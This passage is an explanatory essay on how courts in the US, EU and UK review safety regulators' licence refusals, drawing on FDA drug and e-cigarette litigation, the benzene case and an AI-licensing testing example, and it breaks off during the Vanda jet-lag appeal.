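# Suing regulators over refusals, and whether the threat of a lawsuit makes them refuse less

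## What happens when a regulator refuses a licence and the company sues?

Companies in several industries need permission from a government safety regulator before they can operate. A drug maker needs it to sell a new medicine, a utility to run a nuclear reactor, and a manufacturer to put a new airliner into service. If the regulator formally refuses, the company can usually challenge the decision in court in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Judges can do much less for the company than most people would guess, which affects how much a regulator needs to fear a lawsuit. Any government that chose to license the most capable AI systems would start from the same rules, unless it wrote new ones.

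### From application to refusal

Corran, an invented company, has developed a tablet for irregular heartbeat and wants to sell it in the United States. It submits an application with its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the drug-approval section of the U.S. Code, the compiled federal statutes, the FDA must refuse a drug if tests show it to be unsafe or if the agency has "insufficient information" to tell whether it is safe.

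The FDA's reviewers conclude that Corran's trial was too small to rule out a dangerous interaction with a common blood thinner. Before any formal refusal, they send Corran a complete response letter, in which they explain that they cannot approve the application as it stands, list the deficiencies and, where they can, recommend a remedy. Corran can run a larger trial and resubmit, withdraw the application and keep the right to apply again, or ask for a hearing, which is in effect an appeal inside the agency. If Corran asks for a hearing, the FDA may approve the drug after all. Otherwise, the dispute goes to the Commissioner, the head of the agency, who can hold a hearing or, if there is no real dispute about the facts, decide without one. If Corran does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn.

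Corran cannot yet sue. Nostrum Pharmaceuticals, a real maker of generic drugs, tried to at this stage. In July 2020 the FDA told Nostrum that its studies of theophylline, an asthma drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic one, were not rigorous enough, and asked for a more demanding trial design. Nostrum disagreed and sued that December. Writing for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, Judge Millett (2022) held in *Nostrum Pharmaceuticals, LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration* that Congress had let courts review only an order refusing an application, and that a complete response letter is an interim step. The court dismissed the case 17 months after Nostrum filed it, without deciding who was right about the trial design.

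That ruling applied a drug statute, but the general American rule is much the same. Courts hear challenges to "final agency action". *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), from the US Congress's Congressional Research Service, gives two tests for whether an action is final: the agency must have finished deciding, and the action must have legal consequences.

Corran asks for its hearing, loses, and receives the Commissioner's order refusing approval. It can now sue over that order, and it has 60 days to do so.

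The company can also lobby at any stage, alongside its other options. It can ask members of Congress, ministers or patient groups to press the FDA to reconsider, or it can press legislators to change the law under which the FDA refused. To lobby, it doesn't have to wait for a final order or meet a filing deadline, and it can use evidence that isn't in the FDA's file.

### What the judges look at

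The court will conduct a judicial review, a check on whether the decision was lawful and reasoned. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, a guide for the public in England and Wales, describes it as a challenge to the way a public body reached a decision rather than to "the rights and wrongs of the conclusion". In a merits appeal, by contrast, the appeal body hears the facts afresh and can substitute its own decision. A court reviewing the refusal of Corran's tablet would therefore consider whether the FDA could lawfully and reasonably conclude that Corran had not shown the tablet was safe enough to sell, whereas a merits appeal would decide whether it is safe enough.

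The judges also normally consider only the administrative record, which is the documents and evidence the regulator had when it decided. If Corran finishes a larger trial during the lawsuit, the judges will not weigh the results themselves. Under the drug statute they can at most order the FDA to consider the new evidence, and only if Corran had good reason for not producing it earlier. They will also usually ignore any objection that Corran did not raise with the agency. A company that plans to sue therefore has to give the agency its evidence and objections while it is still applying, and a regulator that expects a lawsuit has to write down its reasons before it refuses.

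### Burden of proof and standard of review

Much of the rest depends on two rules that are easily confused. The burden of proof is the duty to establish a point, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence leaves the point open. Here it applies to the argument between Corran and the FDA. The standard of review is how closely a court examines the regulator's decision, which here is the FDA's resolution of that argument.

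American drug law puts the burden on Corran, since insufficient information is itself a ground for refusal. It then sets an undemanding standard of review for the facts: if "substantial evidence" supports the FDA's findings, the court must accept them. (Confusingly, the same section uses "substantial evidence" for the well-controlled trials with which an applicant must prove that its drug works. The phrase has a different meaning in each place.)

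The burden of proof and the standard of review are separate rules, and changing either can change the result. If the data on Corran's blood thinner are inconclusive and Corran has the burden, the FDA is right to refuse and the court will uphold the refusal. If Congress instead required the FDA to approve any drug it could not show to be dangerous, a court that deferred to the agency just as much would overturn the refusal on the same data, because inconclusive data do not show danger. If the burden stayed on Corran but a tribunal heard the experts itself, the tribunal could decide that the trial was large enough. Corran would still have to prove its case, but to the tribunal rather than the FDA.

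A real dispute over e-cigarettes, *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, followed the same pattern. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025), the FDA must refuse a new tobacco product if there is "a lack of a showing" that allowing it would be appropriate for the protection of public health. So the burden of proof is on the applicant. In September 2021 the FDA refused sweet-flavoured liquids from two manufacturers. It found no strong evidence that these flavours offered adult smokers enough extra benefit over tobacco-flavoured products to outweigh the risks, mainly their appeal to young people.

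The manufacturers argued that the FDA had told applicants to expect one set of requirements and then applied another. They sued under the usual American standard, arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which judges ask whether a decision was reasonable and reasonably explained. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed with them. In 2025 a unanimous Supreme Court largely reversed that ruling, finding the refusals consistent enough with the FDA's earlier guidance, and returned one unresolved question to the lower court. The judges never had to decide for themselves whether sweet-flavoured e-cigarettes do more good than harm.

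Courts also tend to give weight to a regulator's own judgement, which lawyers call deference. They are sometimes especially deferential about scientific predictions.

### Winning usually buys a second decision

If Corran wins, it still has no licence. The court normally sends the case back to the regulator to decide again, which is called a remand.

The U.S. Supreme Court stated the rule plainly in *Harry C. Calcutt, III v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023), though the case concerned penalties against a banker, not a licence refusal. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises banks, had barred the former head of a Michigan bank from the industry and fined him $125,000. An appeals court found two legal errors in the FDIC's reasoning, but reviewed the evidence itself and upheld the penalties. The Supreme Court reversed. Judges must assess a decision on the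 grounds the agency gave, and if they find a legal error, they must send the decision back to the agency. They can make an exception when the outcome is not in doubt, but the Court has applied this narrowly, as when the law leaves the agency no choice.

Judges may not uphold a badly reasoned refusal by supplying better reasons, and by the same logic they do not ordinarily grant the licence themselves. American courts usually also "set aside" an unlawful decision, which on the traditional view strips it of all legal effect, as the Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) explains. But setting aside the refusal would leave Corran with an undecided application, which the FDA could refuse again for sounder reasons. In English law too, a public body can make the same decision again, provided it does so lawfully.

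An FDA refusal remains in force during the lawsuit unless the court grants a stay, which is an order suspending a decision while a challenge is heard. A stay would do almost nothing for Corran, because the tablet was never on sale and suspending a refusal does not create an approval. But a stay can matter a great deal to a company whose product is already on sale. The e-cigarette maker Juul Labs filed its *Emergency Motion for Administrative Stay* (2022) with the D.C. Circuit one day after the FDA's refusal.

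### The American, European and British routes

In the United States, a drug company usually challenges a refusal as Corran did, first in a hearing inside the agency and then directly in a federal appeals court, either the one for its home region or the D.C. Circuit. The choice of court can matter. When the FDA refused some of R.J. Reynolds's e-cigarettes, the North Carolina company sued together with retailers in the Fifth Circuit, whose judges were friendlier to applicants than those in the company's home circuit. The Supreme Court held that retailers could also challenge a refusal.

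A company refused by an EU body can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the decision. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* gives it two months to bring the case. An annulled decision is treated as if it had never existed, and the body that took it must act on the judgment. Cases take about 20 months on average, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *About the General Court*. The General Court can change the size of a fine itself, but has no general power to rewrite other decisions. Some agencies, including the EU Chemicals Agency, have an independent board of appeal that reviews a decision before the court does.

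In England and Wales, a company seeking judicial review goes to the Administrative Court, part of the High Court. It first needs the court's permission, for which it must show that its case is reasonably arguable. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Overview of the Administrative Court* warns of strict time limits. Judicial review is a last resort, available where the company has no other adequate legal remedy (Chambers and Partners, *Public & Administrative Law & Judicial Review 2026*), so if Parliament has provided an appeal to a tribunal, the company normally has to use that.

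### Safety cases

Some regulators check whether the applicant meets each requirement on a checklist. Others ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator of an oil platform, for instance, would explain how a fire could start, what would stop it from spreading, how the crew would escape, and why the evidence for each step is good enough. Safety cases suit complicated or new technology, where the operator understands its system better than any official who might write the checklist.

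Requiring a safety case also places the burden of proof on the operator, but this only matters if the regulator can reject the operator's argument. An operator that expects approval whatever it submits has little reason to spend money looking for weak steps in its reasoning when it can hide them for free, so the safety case becomes a formality.

Rejecting a safety case is easier to challenge in court than failing an applicant on a checklist, though. The official has to explain why the argument is unconvincing, often without a numerical threshold to cite, and the applicant can reply that nobody told it in advance what would have been convincing. The e-cigarette makers made much the same complaint about the FDA, but the Supreme Court accepted that the agency could work out its standard case by case as it judged applications. That is encouraging for regulators that rely on safety cases, at least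 in the United States.

### Three things litigation might do to a regulator

A regulator has reason to worry about being sued because it can lose staff time, reputation and some control over its timetable. But it keeps the power to decide again, and under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main American statute on agency decisions, it does not have to pay damages.

An official who only wanted to stay out of court would generally do better to approve a licence than to refuse it. A refused company has an obvious injury and can sue. People who might be harmed by a licence often cannot, because American courts turn away plaintiffs who have no concrete injury of their own and are suing only to protect the public interest.

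The regulator may refuse less often, because officials who expect a lawsuit avoid refusals they think are justified. This is called the chilling effect. Corran's reviewers would still believe the trial was too small but would approve the tablet anyway, perhaps with a warning on the label.

The regulator may also go on refusing, but less visibly. The FDA could keep asking Corran for more analyses, or informally suggest that it withdraw its application. This is attractive to the regulator because courts review only final decisions, so without a final order the company usually has nothing to sue over. The U.S. Code offers a partial remedy by letting courts compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed", but a company that asks for this is suing the officials who are still considering its application.

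The third possibility is that the regulator refuses but gives better reasons. Corran's reviewers would expect hostile lawyers to read the file, so they would spell out how many patients the trial needed and why, and what could happen to patients taking both drugs.

The first two effects are hard to tell apart from outside because both reduce the number of formal refusals. The third can also reduce it, if officials try to write out their reasons and find they have none. That reduction is not a chilling effect, which happens only when officials drop refusals they still believe are right.

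## How much must a regulator prove for its refusal to survive in court?

A regulator needs very little proof if the law puts the burden on the applicant, as it did with Corran's tablet, and much more if the regulator bears the burden. A refusal can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. The FDA won an e-cigarette case in the Supreme Court in 2025, then lost another in 2026 because of how it had adopted the standard it was applying.

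### Who has to prove what

American workplace safety law, unlike the drug and tobacco laws, puts the burden of proof on the regulator, and a 1980 Supreme Court ruling shows how that burden can cause a regulator to lose in court.

Benzene is a solvent and an ingredient of petrol. By the 1970s, studies had linked it to leukaemia in workers who breathed in large amounts, such as Turkish shoemakers exposed to 150 to 650 parts per million (ppm). The legal limit in American workplaces was 10 ppm. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut it to 1 ppm, without finding that exposure at 10 ppm had ever caused leukaemia. OSHA was following its policy for all carcinogens, which was to presume that no exposure was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and then set the limit at the lowest level employers could feasibly meet.

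The U.S. Supreme Court struck the new limit down in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million posed a significant risk. Only two other justices joined that passage. Justice Powell agreed with them that OSHA had exceeded its power by making industry prove a safe level, and Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote because he thought Congress had delegated too much of its power.

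Stevens wrote that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty to meet this threshold, and that it could lean towards caution in reading the data so long as reputable scientists backed its assumptions. He thought a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour. An industry witness had estimated at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, or roughly one worker in 2,000 over a 45-year working life. OSHA could have called this risk significant and defended that judgement. Instead, it replied that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely. In 1987 it adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with estimates of the risk.

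In formal American hearings, whoever proposes a rule or an order normally has to prove the case for it. OSHA wanted a new rule, so it had the burden of proof. A company applying for a licence is asking for an order, so it normally has the burden. Congress can change this, and Stevens noted that for some toxic substances it had made companies prove safety.

### A thousand tests without a failure

Suppose an AI developer wants to sell a system, and the law allows at most one dangerous failure in every 1,000 uses. The developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures.

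A run of 1,000 clean tests is only weak evidence that a system meets a legal limit of one failure per 1,000 uses. A system that fails exactly at the limit has about a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests (0.999 to the power of 1,000), and one that fails twice as often has about a 14% chance. The chance falls to 5% only when the true failure rate reaches about 3 in 1,000, so statisticians would give that rate as the 95% upper bound. (The shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean tests.) The developer would need about 3,000 clean tests to bring the bound down to the legal limit. These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use, which favors the developer.

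If the developer needs a licence and must prove that its system meets the limit, the regulator can refuse because the tests don't rule out that the system is three times as dangerous as the law allows. A court would have no good reason to overturn the refusal.

Now suppose that nobody needs a licence, and the regulator may ban any system it can show to be over the limit. Its 1,000 tests of a system found no failures. Someone who began by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely would now put the chance that the system exceeds the limit at about 37%. That is below even the benzene case's threshold of "more likely than not", so a ban on this evidence would fail, although the system and the tests are the same as before.

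The licence refusal also depends on the regulator's choice of a 95% confidence threshold. A regulator that required only 60% would have to approve the system, because 1,000 clean tests give about 63% confidence that it meets the limit. If no statute sets the threshold, the regulator has to choose it. Judges would probably defer to 95% if the regulator explained its choice. But if it held every applicant to 95% without ever consulting on the number, the developer could separately argue that it should have consulted. The FDA lost on that argument in 2026.

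### The two meanings of "substantial evidence"

American drug law uses the term "substantial evidence" for two very different standards. A company must support its claim that a drug works with adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical trials, by experts qualified to judge whether it does. The FDA has traditionally read this as requiring two convincing trials, although it can accept one trial with other supporting evidence. If the company challenges a refusal in court, the FDA needs only relevant evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate to support its finding. That evidence can be quite thin, and it doesn't have to outweigh the evidence on the other side.

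Take a company with two trials of the same drug, one successful and one not. The FDA refuses the drug, finding no substantial evidence that it works. The company sues, and the court asks whether substantial evidence supports the FDA's finding. The failed trial will probably do. If the FDA had approved the drug because it found the successful trial more convincing, a court could well have upheld that too. (Where a company's trials plainly fall short, the FDA may even refuse without holding a hearing, a power that Vanda Pharmaceuticals has fought in court.)

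Very little evidence can be enough, as an e-cigarette case shows. NicQuid, which makes nicotine liquids, argued that its Sweet Leaf liquid was tobacco-flavoured, which would have spared it the FDA's stricter treatment of other flavours. The FDA disagreed, citing the company's own description of the product as "[a] sweet turn on your favorite bold tobacco flavor". Judge Smith (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit in *NicQuid v. FDA*, accepted in a footnote that this description was substantial evidence.

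### What the judges check

Judges review an agency's reasoning more strictly than its factual findings. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), they can uphold a decision only on the grounds the agency gave, so government lawyers can't repair a weak refusal letter once the lawsuit starts. Justice Stevens applied the same rule in the benzene case when he declined to consider findings that OSHA might have made but hadn't.

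The agency must also have addressed the evidence and the obvious alternatives. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), over a rule that would have made carmakers install airbags or automatic seat belts. The traffic safety agency scrapped the rule because manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach, so the rule might not have saved many lives. The Supreme Court set the decision aside because, even if the agency was right about the belts, it had never considered simply requiring airbags. The Court said that a decision is arbitrary if, among other faults, the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicted its own evidence. An official refusing a licence should therefore answer the applicant's best study, even if only in a paragraph.

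Judges defer more to an agency's scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, also from 1983, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that certain nuclear wastes, once in permanent storage, would have no significant effect on the environment. An environmental group objected that nobody could know this. The Supreme Court upheld the Commission, holding that courts should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Regulators like to cite this case to defend refusals, but the same deference protects lenient decisions, including this one, which made reactors easier to license.

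For 40 years American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Courts still defer to agencies on findings of fact, and Congress can still give an agency discretion by using a word such as "appropriate" in a statute. The law firm Carlton Fields read the 2025 e-cigarette ruling as a reminder that deference had survived *Loper Bright*. A regulator is therefore more likely to win an argument about whether a product meets the legal test than one about whether the law covers the product at all.

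Two more checks were central to the e-cigarette cases. An agency may depart from its earlier guidance, but it must acknowledge the change, give reasons, and consider companies that seriously relied on the old position. A court should overlook a harmless error, meaning a mistake that made no difference.

*Chenery* lets judges uphold a refusal only for the reasons the agency gave, so it is hard to see how the harmless-error rule can let them uphold it because the agency would have refused anyway. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Supreme Court had avoided the problem by discussing each rule without the other. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), it told courts to apply the ordinary harmless-error rule and didn't mention *Chenery*, while in *Calcutt*, the 2023 banking case, it insisted on sending decisions back to the agency and didn't mention harmless error.

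### Triton, Vapetasia and the FDA

Triton Distribution and Vapetasia, the manufacturers in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, wanted to sell vaping liquids with names like "Rainbow Road" and "Jimmy the Juice Peachy Strawberry". Before the 2020 application deadline, the FDA had published guidance suggesting that companies would probably not need new long-term studies. It had also said that a plan for keeping the products away from young people would be "critical", according to Howe's *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*. Both companies submitted marketing plans, but the FDA refused their applications without considering the plans.

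The two refusals were part of a batch in which the FDA denied more than a million applications for flavoured products, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). Many companies sued, and most appeals courts sided with the agency. The Fifth Circuit ruled against it, and in 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, set aside several refusals because the FDA hadn't looked at the marketing plans. The D.C. Circuit considered the same omission that year and found it harmless. Robinson (2025), in *Justices Side With FDA on E-Cigarettes in New Fifth Circuit Snub*, slightly overstates the agency's success by describing the Fifth Circuit as the only one to rule against it.

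In January 2024 the full Fifth Circuit went much further, holding that the FDA had given no fair notice that it would require long-term studies, had failed to acknowledge or explain its change of position, and had ignored the companies' reasonable reliance on the old guidance. That July a panel of the Fifth Circuit (2024) found no basis for distinguishing five more consolidated cases from that one.

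On April 2, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the Fifth Circuit's ruling. Justice Alito criticized the FDA's guidance, which he thought showed an agency "feeling its way toward a final stance" and unable or unwilling to spell out what it wanted. But he found the refusals "sufficiently consistent" with the guidance on the scientific evidence companies needed, the comparison with tobacco-flavoured products, and the types of device the FDA would act against. The FDA had phrased much of its guidance conditionally, but the Fifth Circuit had treated it as a firm promise. Justice Sotomayor added that she thought the agency had simply given manufacturers some flexibility about the form of their evidence.

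The companies carried the burden of proof, which helped the FDA. If the agency had needed to show that a flavour such as "Rainbow Road" would do more harm than good, it would have had to estimate how many adults the flavour would help to quit smoking, and nobody had good evidence on that.

The FDA did not contest the Fifth Circuit's finding that the agency had changed its position on the marketing plans. The agency argued that reading them would have made no difference, because it had since read very similar plans from other manufacturers and refused those companies too. The Fifth Circuit had rejected this argument using the wrong legal standard, according to the summary of the holding in SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*. The justices told the appeals court to reconsider the question. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision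 Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) noted that they gave it little guidance on how to do so.

They also did not decide whether the FDA should have made its standard into a formal rule before applying it. The companies had suggested that this required notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers public comments. The Supreme Court had not agreed to hear that argument, and Alito expressed no view on it.

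### Three rulings in the summer of 2026

The appeals courts have since split over that remaining question. The disputed standard, called the comparative-efficacy standard, requires a company to show that its flavoured e-cigarette does more to help adult smokers switch or quit than a tobacco-flavoured one.

The FDA won the first round in June 2026, when Judge Wilson (2026), writing for a Fifth Circuit panel, upheld its refusal of menthol products from a company called VDX Distro. VDX argued that the FDA's standard was really a "tobacco product standard", which under the tobacco law needs its own rulemaking procedure. The court disagreed, calling it "a balancing test, not a ban". *The Battle over Flavor* (Petrikovsky and Hull, 2026) recounts that this time the FDA had read the marketing plan and explained that it contained nothing new and too few safeguards against sales to young people. That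 satisfied the court, so the omission that had kept Triton's case alive turned out to be easy to fix.

On August 10 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the West, also ruled for the FDA. It held in *Drip More v. FDA* that the comparative-efficacy standard does not require notice and comment. Nine days later the Fifth Circuit held in *NicQuid* that it does. The FDA is likely to seek review from the full Fifth Circuit or the Supreme Court, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026).

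Smith, who had also sat on the VDX panel, asked in *NicQuid* whether the standard imposed obligations and whether it left officials free to decide each case. He concluded that it bound officials. Petitioners had shown that the FDA had refused more than 1.2 million flavoured products and approved four, all menthol. He did not believe that a million refusals could rest on materially identical facts, and thought it more likely that reviewers were checking for a particular type of study and refusing any application without one. The court vacated the refusals in all seven consolidated cases and told the FDA to rethink the standard, adopt it through notice and comment, or find another lawful approach.

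The FDA had a reasonable answer. Since its second *Chenery* decision in 1947, the Supreme Court has generally let agencies develop their standards either by rule or case by case, and the FDA said it had assessed NicQuid's application individually. It also had a recent counterexample. In May 2026 it authorised four Glas products, two menthol, one blueberry and one mango, even though Glas's own trial had not shown that they beat tobacco flavour. The FDA had decided that the device's built-in age checks reduced the risk to young people so much that Glas didn't need to show an extra benefit for adults. The agency seems to have weighed that application on its merits. Smith replied in a footnote that four more approvals among more than a million refusals still suggested a ban in practice. Approval does seem to be rare, but a strict balancing test applied to weak applications would explain the numbers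 nearly as well as a mechanical checklist would. His better evidence is that FDA reviewers worked from internal memos, which an earlier panel had read as removing their discretion.

*NicQuid* does not require the FDA to have more evidence. In Continuum of Risk's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* (2026), the companies' own lawyers accept that the court neither rejected the standard on its merits nor ordered the FDA to approve anything. The agency can still consider whether a flavoured product helps smokers more than a plain one.

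After *NicQuid*, an agency that treats similar applicants alike may be accused, at least in the Fifth Circuit, of making a rule without consulting anyone, while one that treats them differently may still be accused of being arbitrary. The Supreme Court's ruling for the FDA seemed to help regulators that judge safety cases one at a time, but *NicQuid* reduces that benefit. It should matter less to a regulator with a handful of applicants a year, each with a different product. The companies' lawyers themselves list new problems, limited experience and questions too dependent on their facts for a general rule as good reasons to develop policy case by case.

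A refusal that survives in court can still have little effect if the regulator does not enforce it. The FDA has been relaxing its enforcement, and in May 2026 it published new enforcement priorities for certain tobacco products on sale without authorisation. Paediatricians, public health groups and parents have sued, alleging that the policy lets e-cigarettes onto the market without the review the law requires (Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*). The tobacco company Altria (2026) alleges in its own lawsuit that the FDA still has a backlog of millions of applications and misses the statutory deadline of 180 days.

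### Manifest error and irrationality

European and British judges start from similar ideas but use different names for them. When an EU body has made a complex scientific assessment, the EU courts ask whether it made a "manifest error", misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion. They do not substitute their own view of the science, but they check that the evidence was accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion. The Court of Justice set out this evidence test in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case. The body must also have examined the file carefully and impartially, and given reasons.

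EU law is more lenient than American law towards a regulator that acts on incomplete evidence, because its precautionary principle allows public authorities to take protective measures before scientists have settled how serious a risk is. In 1998 the EU withdrew its authorisation for virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, because it feared that resistant bacteria would pass to people. Its own scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk. Pfizer, the manufacturer, sued and lost in 2002. The court held that the EU could depart from its experts' advice if it gave reasons of comparable scientific weight. The EU did not have to wait until the danger was fully apparent, but it could not act on pure conjecture. A benzene limit like OSHA's might have had a better chance under this approach, since nobody doubted that benzene caused leukaemia at high doses.

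The English test of irrationality comes from *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947), in which a cinema sued over being allowed to open on Sundays only if it admitted no children under 15. The Court of Appeal upheld the condition, explaining that it could intervene only if the decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. Judges today also look for serious errors of logic or method, but they defer more to regulators on technical predictions. When the Environment Agency used a model of salmon stocks to cut a Severn fisherman's permitted catch to a small fraction of its usual size, a High Court judge found the decision irrational, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in 2016. The fisherman still won, because the Supreme Court held in 2018 that imposing the limit without compensation violated his property rights under the European Convention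 on Human Rights.

Of the three legal systems, England's probably protects refusals the most. Its test of irrationality is narrow, and Parliament has told the courts to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. Under that rule, the FDA's failure to read Triton's marketing plan would probably not have mattered. England also has no general equivalent of American notice-and-comment rulemaking, although its judges object when officials follow a secret policy that conflicts with the published one. The EU courts protect refusals almost as much, and they may be friendlier than English or American courts to a regulator that has to prove danger, but they are stricter about the reasons officials give and how carefully they examined the file. American courts defer heavily to regulators on science, but regulators there face more procedural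 traps, and applicants have some choice over which judges hear the case.

These differences matter less than the burden of proof. The developer with 1,000 clean tests would probably lose its challenge to a licence refusal in all three systems. It would have a better chance in a merits appeal, where the tribunal could decide that 63% confidence was enough.

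## How have drug companies fought refusals by medicines regulators?

Unlike most licensing laws, American drug law lets a company ask for a formal hearing, with witnesses and a presiding judge, before a refusal becomes final. The FDA hardly ever holds one. Vanda Pharmaceuticals, a small Washington company, spent years asking for a hearing on whether its sleep drug treats jet lag, and in August 2025 a court ruled that the FDA had been wrong to deny the request. European companies can't ask for such a hearing, and two of them instead attacked the impartiality of the experts who had advised the regulator.

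### From the first letter to the appeals court

The procedure has more stages than Corran's story suggested, and the FDA can cut it short. Garcia (2025) described the stages for the D.C. Circuit in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration*. The statute gives the FDA 180 days to either approve an application or offer the company an opportunity for a hearing. In practice, the agency follows timetables negotiated with the industry, which are usually longer, and sends a complete response letter if it isn't satisfied. The company then has the options that Corran had, and can also take its disagreement to more senior officials.

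A company that asks for a hearing receives a "notice of opportunity for a hearing". In it, the FDA mostly explains why it proposes to refuse the drug. The notice doesn't commit the agency to holding a hearing. The FDA published Vanda's notice in October 2022, under the title *Proposal To Refuse To Approve a New Drug Application Supplement for HETLIOZ*. Vanda then had 30 days to request a hearing and 60 days to file the studies and analyses that it thought justified one.

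The FDA reads those papers and decides whether they raise "a genuine and substantial issue of fact". If they don't, it can refuse the drug without a hearing. It calls this summary judgment, after the civil court procedure for deciding a case without a trial. If they do, a presiding officer hears the witnesses and writes an initial decision, which the losing side can appeal to the Commissioner. A company can challenge the final refusal in a federal appeals court whether or not it got a hearing.

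In 1962 Congress told the FDA to check that medicines were effective as well as safe, including those already on sale. A hearing for every doubtful product would have taken decades, so in 1970 the FDA wrote summary judgment rules that let it refuse a hearing when the company's own papers showed that it must lose. The Supreme Court approved this approach in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), holding that Congress could not have meant to require a hearing in such cases. It also held that the company, Hynson, had submitted enough evidence to deserve a hearing.

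The same agency proposes the refusal and decides whether anyone could reasonably dispute it. The company has a little protection because the Commissioner's office makes the decision, while the drug reviewers act as one of the parties.

### Vanda's application

Vanda already sold tasimelteon, under the name Hetlioz, for a rare disorder of the body clock when it applied in 2018 to sell the drug for jet lag as well. The company submitted five clinical trials but relied mainly on three. In two of those three, researchers moved volunteers' bedtimes earlier in a laboratory to imitate an eastward flight.

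For their main measure, the researchers used recordings of brain activity to assess either how quickly people fell into lasting sleep or how well they slept during the first two-thirds of the night. Tasimelteon did better than the placebo on the chosen measure in all three trials. The researchers also asked people how alert they felt the next day, using two scales. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale is a numbered list of descriptions such as "alert" and "rather alert", and on a visual analogue scale people mark a point along a line.

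In its 2019 complete response letter, the FDA's drug centre objected that Vanda had measured sleepiness but not the other important effects of jet lag, and called the Karolinska scale "not fit-for-purpose". Vanda met the agency repeatedly and filed two formal disputes with senior officials, arguing that the drug should be approved for jet lag or, failing that, for the insomnia that comes with it, but it lost both disputes.

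Vanda asked for an opportunity for a hearing in June 2022. According to Vanda Pharmaceuticals' *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to investors, it sued that September to make the FDA publish the required notice, which the agency did in October. Vanda requested the hearing in November, but the FDA had not answered after more than a year. In January 2024 a federal district court in Washington ruled that the delay violated the statute and ordered the FDA to resolve the application or start a hearing by March 5. On February 29 the FDA refused to approve the drug or hold a hearing.

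The statute gives the FDA 180 days from an application to offer a hearing and at most 120 more to start it, so a hearing should begin within about ten months. Vanda waited more than five years before the FDA refused to hold one. The FDA wasn't responsible for all of that delay, because Vanda spent nearly three years on meetings and internal disputes before it asked for a hearing. A company that wins a lawsuit over delay can only make the regulator decide, and a regulator with a deadline can often decide fastest by refusing.

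### Does feeling alert mean functioning well?

The FDA refused tasimelteon mainly because it was not convinced that the drug improved how well people functioned the day after a flight. It had defined jet lag as both disturbed sleep and impaired functioning the next day, and it wanted evidence that the drug improved both. Vanda's volunteers had reported feeling more alert, but someone can feel alert and still drive badly, and the FDA wrote that the link between the two "cannot be assumed".

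Vanda had filed five expert declarations in support of its request. Daniel Combs argued that scores on the Karolinska scale closely track tests of cognitive function, and he cited studies, including research linking lost sleep to dangerous mistakes. Thomas Roth cited five earlier jet-lag studies that had used the same scale, and reasoned that daytime sleepiness is itself part of daytime functioning.

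The FDA replied that Vanda had not identified reliable evidence for these claims. Where it did discuss the studies, some of its objections were weak. It set aside two studies because the volunteers were Swedish or Chinese rather than American, and objected that a third study had labelled the points on the scale slightly differently. It also suggested that volunteers might not understand that "rather alert" means less alert than "alert", although the scale numbers the answers and lists them in order.

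The FDA's statistical objection was stronger. Vanda had not decided in advance how it would analyse some of the secondary measurements, and a company that decides afterwards can pick whichever result looks good. Testing a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, gives about a 64% chance of at least one apparent benefit. In another declaration, Dr. Platt accepted that fixing the analysis first is normally best practice, but pooled the three trials and argued that the risk of a false positive here was negligible. The FDA's final decision addressed this only in a footnote citing the drug centre's reply.

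### What Vanda lost and what it won

Vanda petitioned the D.C. Circuit, which heard the case in January 2025 and ruled on August 15. Garcia rejected four of the company's arguments.

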